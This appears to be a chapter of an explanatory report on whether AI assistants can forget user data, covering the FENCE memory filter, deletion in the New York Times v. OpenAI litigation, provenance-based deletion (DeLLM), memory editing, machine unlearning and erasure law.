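People may need to tell an assistant something that they don't want it to bring up again. Xu and colleagues collected 179 examples from 146 people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, and grouped the information into 15 categories. Some categories, such as health and finances, are familiar from privacy law, but others, such as negative self-image and conflicts with friends or colleagues, are not. Context also mattered within a category. For example, someone might be happy for an assistant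 to remember their profession but not their search for another job.

The team then built a test assistant called FENCE. Users choose which of 15 categories to protect, and all are on by default. When a local model detects a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and, unless the user objects, deletes it after 24 hours. The cloud model still receives the message, so the user shares just as much with the provider when sending it.

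Fifteen people tried FENCE and a version with ordinary memory controls, in varying order. All had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they had more reason than most to look for a way. Even so, only three found the memory settings in the ordinary version. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One person deleted both the chat and the memories to "cover my bases" and still wasn't sure it had worked.

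With FENCE, 12 of the 15 people found the assistant's memory easier to understand, and 10 trusted it more. Seven reported less mental effort and two reported more, a difference that could be due to chance. People no longer had to search for individual memories, but they had to make new decisions about categories and exceptions. One person pointed out that a fictional character's trauma would trigger the filter, though a novelist would want the assistant to remember it. One sensitive remark in a long conversation could also exclude months of useful work.

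Xu and colleagues also checked the local model on 1,300 messages. It found 82% of the categories that human reviewers had marked, and 68% of its labels were right. A system like this would let some sensitive conversations into memory. Participants' trust increased after an hour with a prepared example, but that doesn't show that they would notice the missed conversations.

Still, the test supports protective defaults more strongly than settings menus. Three of 15 people found the menu when they had a specific reason to look, while the default rule only required people to leave it on.

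### False reassurance

A visible control might lead people to share more because they believe it protects them better than it does. The effect on sharing remains a hypothesis, but there is good evidence that people overestimate this protection. Malki and colleagues found that 36% of users thought opting out of training would also remove what a model had already learned from their chats. Almost half thought deleting their chat history would do the same within days.

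The evidence on how much people share is weaker. People said they would be more willing to use a chatbot for emotional support when it offered deletion and anonymity. One FENCE participant became more willing to keep using the system after seeing it detect and protect sensitive information. Neither result is a measure of how much people then revealed. A direct test would give similar people the same assistant, show only some of them a "protected" label, and compare what they typed over several weeks.

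Sharing more can be a good result. If a control works, Joan can describe her symptoms more fully and get a better answer. Sharing more is most dangerous when the software provides less protection than its label indicates, as would happen if FENCE marked one conversation as protected and missed the next.

### Warning fatigue

People may also stop reading warnings that appear too often. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether they do. The students used the privacy panel in a single session of about an hour, while Joan might use one for years.

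If she sends 20 messages a day, a rough estimate is that she would see more than 40 warnings a week. In Karnam and colleagues' data, 22% of exchanges contained personal data, which would mean four or five justified warnings a day. Casper, the early browser filter, wrongly flagged a name in about 13% of prompts that didn't contain one, which would add about two false alarms a day from her other messages. A detector tuned to miss less, as Rescriber's users wanted, would probably produce more warnings.

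Designers can reduce the number of decisions users have to make. The students' panel had a button that anonymised every detail of one type at once, and FENCE applies a rule that the user sets in advance. But if Joan presses the button every time without reading the list, she is no longer choosing what to share.

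## Does deleting a conversation remove the data?

If Joan sends something she meant to hide, she can still delete the chat, but this removes her information only if it also deletes any other copies.

| Copy | After Joan deletes the chat |
|---|---|
| Chat on her screen | Disappears at once |
| Provider's stored copy and logs | Normally go within about 30 days |
| Backups | Go when the provider overwrites them |
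| Search index | Keeps a numerical version of each message until the software removes that too |
| Memory entries and summaries | May stay |
| Replies in other chats that repeat the fact | Stay |
| De-identified copies | Stay, because the provider can't match them to her |
| Trained model | Doesn't change |

A provider can clear its logs, backups and indexes on a schedule. It can clear the replies and summaries that came from a deleted message only if its software keeps a record of that link. Removing the message's influence from a trained model is harder still, because the model doesn't store the message as a separate item.

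A court can also stop a deletion that would otherwise have worked, as ChatGPT users found in 2025.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its journalism without permission to build AI products. Other news organisations, including the Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, also sued. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs, which could show how often it repeated their articles to users.

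Deleted chats might contain a disproportionate share of the evidence, because someone who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall, for example, might have deleted the chat to hide it. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep every output log that it would normally have deleted, and to store them separately.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as most companies that use the models through OpenAI's API. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans, and customers with zero data retention. A hospital with an Enterprise account could therefore still have its chats erased on schedule, but a patient with a personal account could not.

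The general duty ended on 26 September 2025 by agreement between the two sides. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving output from certain agreed accounts. In October 2025 OpenAI described the remaining store as user data from April to September 2025, accessible only to a small legal and security team. The period probably begins in April because chats that users deleted that month were still within the 30-day window when the order arrived.

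If Joan had written and deleted her appeal in June 2025, it would have belonged in that store, but OpenAI could erase a similar chat written by a user in Dublin once the agreement took effect.

The parties dispute whether OpenAI saved everything. The company said in June 2025 that it was taking steps to comply. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it kept deleting data, and that more than a million conversations selected for a later sample were gone by the time OpenAI came to produce it. The plaintiffs are not neutral, and the public version of their motion is heavily redacted. But Wang had said in February that compliance with the order was still an open issue. OpenAI replied in August that the news outlets were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

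The same motion contains some of the best outside evidence that ordinary deletion works. The News Plaintiffs complain that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer logs because users had deleted the chats or switched off their history. The plaintiffs have a strong motive to find those chats and a court's help in looking, yet they say the chats are gone. They also say that OpenAI made tens of billions of other logs unsearchable by compressing them. Compression doesn't delete data, and somebody willing to pay for the computing time can reverse it.

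### Twenty million conversations

The news outlets first asked for 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, with identifying details removed, but then refused to hand over the whole sample. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and later refused to reconsider. OpenAI also took its objections to the district judge. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers copied news articles. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang reasoned that chats without any news content could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence.

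District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought these were sufficiently protected by the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order restricting what the parties may do with evidence. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein said that case was different because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, according to the National Law Review.

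The sample is small compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, so any single chat was unlikely to be included, but a person with many chats was much more likely to have at least one in the sample. If the pool contained 20 billion chats and the selection was random, each chat had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Someone with 1,000 chats in the pool had a 63% chance of having at least one included (1 − 0.999^1000).

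Removing the identifying details was difficult. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered a version in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. The lighter version is more useful as evidence but presumably contains more of the ordinary wording from which a model with web search can identify people. Joan's filter faces the same trade-off with a single letter. The safeguard against identification here is the court's order on the use of evidence, so users depend on the lawyers and experts to obey it.

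In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs. They date from before the company added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as anonymous conversations that had only recently come to light. The sanctions motion describes 78 million de-identified chats, which are probably part of the same material.

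OpenAI's deletion rules exempt de-identified chats, so these extra copies matter more than the sample for someone who wants a chat erased. None of these accounts shows whether users had deleted any of the originals, but a user who had could not have found the copy or asked for its removal.

The case is still open. The news outlets want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to tell the jury about the deletions. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and in November he allowed non-parties to file 56 briefs. He had not ruled by 11 November, when Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

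### What a filter or a private key would have changed

A filter on Joan's laptop would have protected her name and policy number whatever the judge decided later. The saved copy of her chat would contain [NAME1] and [POLICY1] instead, so OpenAI couldn't have exposed the originals by redacting too little. The copy would still include her diagnosis, and it would stay linked to her account at least until OpenAI prepared the chat for the other side.

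If Joan alone had held the key to her stored chats, OpenAI could have preserved only encrypted text, which it couldn't have searched for news articles. But a court could order a provider to save a readable copy while the model is answering. This order only required OpenAI to keep what it would otherwise delete, and OpenAI says that chats under zero data retention were unaffected because it never stored them. A sealed server that deletes each request would make a broader order harder to carry out secretly, because the operator would have to publish the changed program.

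The news outlets could fairly object that all of this destroys evidence. If ChatGPT does reproduce their articles for paying customers, the logs are the most direct proof, and a company shouldn't escape a valid claim by arranging to have no record of what its product wrote. The outlets could still test the model with their own prompts, but that would show what it can reproduce, not how often users receive it.

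### How one fact spreads

Joan may want to delete one fact and keep everything else. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows why deleting the message that states the fact isn't enough. An assistant reads some earlier messages before writing each reply, so the fact can pass into a reply, and from there into later replies that never drew on the original message.

Suppose Joan's history contains these five items:

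| Item | Content | Earlier items the model read |
|---|---|---|
| A | Joan's statement that she has multiple sclerosis | None |
| B | Advice to swim in a cool pool, because heat can worsen her symptoms | A |
| C | Instructions for rotating a PDF | None |
| D | A plan for Saturday, with an early swim "before the heat affects you" | B |
| E | A summary of her habits and interests | B, C, D |

A search for "multiple sclerosis" finds only item A. Yet B, D and perhaps E still suggest an illness that heat makes worse.

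Ohrimenko's rule is that deleting a message also deletes everything the model wrote after reading it, everything it wrote after reading those replies, and so on. The software can apply this rule if it keeps a provenance graph, which records what the model read before writing each reply. When the user deletes A, the software follows the links to B, then to D and E. It deletes all four and keeps C, and can then write a new summary from C alone.

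Current assistants can retain information after a user asks them to forget it or deletes the prompt that contained it. When Ohrimenko asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it reappeared in the next exchange. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and replied that it wouldn't retain it, then referred to it again because the fact was still in the chat. Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its replies still revealed the information. Ohrimenko reported this behaviour to the companies, which acknowledged the reports.

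Assistants usually use the latest exchange as context for each reply, which links every message to the one before. Under this rule, deleting one message would delete everything after it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model only the stored messages closest in meaning to the new question, five at most.

In one test, simulated users told each system ten facts about themselves and later asked it to delete one. In another test, the facts were about fictional authors. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, could still answer questions about the deleted facts.

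| System | Personal facts: before / after | Fictional authors: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory, told to forget | 100% / 96% | 75% / 70% |
| DeLLM | 100% / 2.5% | 95% / 27.5% |
| No memory at all | 1% / 1% | 32.5% / 32.5% |

The last row shows how often the model was right by guessing, so DeLLM did about as well as possible. Simply telling a model to forget barely helped. With GPT-5 nano, accuracy on the fictional authors even rose from 89% to 95%, perhaps because the request repeated the fact the model was supposed to forget.

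DeLLM also kept the other facts. Ohrimenko compared it with software that deletes every message similar in meaning to the deletion request. To erase as much as DeLLM, that software had to remove so many messages that accuracy on the facts users wanted to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%. However, with DeLLM the model sometimes lacks a message it needs. It correctly answered 79% of questions about long conversations between two people, compared with 84% when it could read everything.

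The graph doesn't connect things that Joan typed herself. If she mentions her illness in one message and her infusion appointments in another, deleting the first leaves the second. DeLLM could show her a list of related messages and ask whether to delete them too, but this brings back the problem of people approving lists they haven't read. Ohrimenko also counts a message as deleted once the model can no longer use it, even if the text is still on a disk. That would stop the assistant from mentioning Joan's illness at a bad moment, but a thief or a court could still obtain the text.

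### Editing what the model has computed

A system may also store the numbers that the model computed from a chat, so that the model doesn't have to process the chat again. These numbers are another copy of the chat's data, so they have to be deleted too.

In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) tried to delete single exchanges from this kind of memory. Ramesh modified Gemma 3, an open model from Google, so that the software records which rows of numbers came from which exchange. Each row has a weight that affects how much the model draws on it. To delete an exchange, the software drops its rows and recalculates the weights of the rest.

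The weights have to add up to 1, and each has an upper limit. With ten rows and a limit of 1/7 each, if two rows belong to the exchange, the weights of the other eight can total up to 8/7, which is enough. If four belong to it, the weights of the other six can total only 6/7, so the software has to rebuild the memory from the text.

Ramesh compared the edited memory with a rerun, in which the model read the same conversation without the deleted exchange. In one conversation, a user said their mortgage pre-approval was $350,000 and later updated it to $400,000. After Ramesh deleted the update, the model with the edited memory answered $350,000, as the rerun did. The model that had only been told to forget still answered $400,000.

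| Test | Told to forget | Memory edited | Rerun without the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations in which the model revealed the deleted answer, out of 96 | 54 | 15 | 13 |
| Questions for which it did so at least once in 200 attempts, out of 18 | 18 | 3 | 3 |

The model sometimes gave the "deleted" answer even in the rerun, because it could guess the answer or find support for it in the remaining text. The difference between 15 and 13 is too small to mean much, particularly as the 96 conversations are 32 conversations in three versions each.

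The edit still left traces. Ramesh used an attack that tries to tell, from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, whether a record was deleted from a memory or was never there. The attack beat the 50% expected from guessing on all 16 records tested, with a typical score of 67%. When Ramesh pooled the scores, the result was close to 50%, so reporting only the pooled result would have hidden the problem.

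These traces probably remain because the model computes the numbers for later messages after reading the earlier ones, so an exchange has already affected the remaining rows by the time the software drops its own. In a smaller test, the edit also went too far, making the deleted answer less likely than it was in the rerun. An attacker could look for suspiciously improbable answers.

The danger to Joan is modest. The attacker would need access to the model's probabilities and a good guess at what she had deleted, and would learn only that she had probably once said it. That could still matter if the guess were about a medical diagnosis.

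The rerun is also the better method on present evidence. In a timing test with eight short records, updating the edited memory took about 25 seconds, while the unmodified model reread the remaining text in 0.7 seconds. The gap could narrow, because Ramesh's software recalculated more than it needed to and rereading a long history takes longer. But an assistant that stores only text and reads it afresh gets the cleaner result without any special method. It still has to delete the right text first, because a rerun reads any later message that repeats the fact. Ohrimenko's graph addresses this problem.

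### Why trained weights are harder

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, in many small steps, each starting from the result of the one before. If Joan's message was in the training data, it slightly altered every later step, and the finished model has no separate row for it. Ohrimenko's rule, applied to training, would mean discarding everything the model learned after it was trained on the message.

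The only sure way to remove a message from a trained model is to retrain the model without it, which no company will do for one user. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. With 20 equal parts, deleting one message means retraining only one model, which takes roughly a twentieth of the computation. But each model then learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious drawback for a language model.

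Most research on machine unlearning tries to adjust a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. The results so far are poor. When Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods in 2024, most reduced the model's ability to recite the unwanted text, but only one avoided leaving strong signs that the text had been in the training data. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities had hidden much of the unwanted knowledge rather than removed it. The models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83% after the team rounded the weights to 4 bits, a routine way to make a model smaller.

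Both 2026 papers still treat this as unsolved. Ohrimenko notes that data can still be extracted after the quicker methods are used, and Ramesh notes that a model may stop giving an answer but keep the information behind it.

These experiments mostly concern large bodies of text, such as books, news articles or sets of invented biographies. A model is much less likely to memorise a message that Joan typed once, but if it does, she has no practical way to have it removed. Opting out before she types therefore protects her better than any request afterwards.

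### What the right to erasure requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The right has exceptions, including one for data the company needs for legal claims. The right clearly applies to stored chats, but regulators have disagreed about whether it applies to a trained model.

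Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights contain only patterns among fragments of words. On this view, a user in Hamburg could demand that her chat logs be erased and object to the model's output about her, but she could not demand a change to the weights.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's national regulators together, took a stricter position in an opinion that December. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, and that the developer must be able to show this. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to delete part of the training data or even the whole model. The opinion is guidance, not a court ruling. It deals mainly with unlawful training and doesn't require a developer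 to retrain a model whenever one person asks.

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but the Federal Trade Commission has made a company delete models. The photo app Everalbum had promised to delete the pictures of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those pictures and the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. If Joan lives in California, she has a right to deletion under state law, and since 2025 that law has recognised that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of producing it. The statute does not specify how a developer should delete one person's information from such a system.

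### Can anyone outside check?

An outsider can sometimes prove that a deletion failed, as Dragos did when it used planted secrets to expose services that ignored zero-retention settings. Joan could try something similar by telling an assistant an invented fact, deleting it, and asking about it a week later. If the assistant repeats the fact, the deletion failed, but even if it doesn't, the text may still be in a log.

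An assistant's own statement about deletion is weak evidence, as the Copilot example shows. A technical audit is better but has a narrow scope. Ramesh checked each edit against an independent calculation, and the near-perfect agreement confirmed that the software had made the intended change. However, the attack still found traces in the same kind of memory, and the check didn't cover transcripts, logs or backups.

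The copyright case is probably the most thorough outside examination of an AI company's deletion practices so far. It has involved at least 14 motions and 11 hearings over access to evidence. OpenAI's main witness on its data systems gave five sworn declarations and had to testify again after the judge found him poorly prepared. The two sides still disagree about what OpenAI deleted and when, and a user with only a help page and a delete button can't establish more than they have.

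It is easier to prove that data is gone when the system limits copying from the start. Outsiders can inspect the program on a sealed server and confirm that it has no instruction to save messages, which is stronger evidence than a promise to erase them later. If a user alone holds the key to their stored chats, they can destroy it and make every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups and copies kept under a court order. This works only if the encryption holds and the provider saved no readable text while the model was answering.
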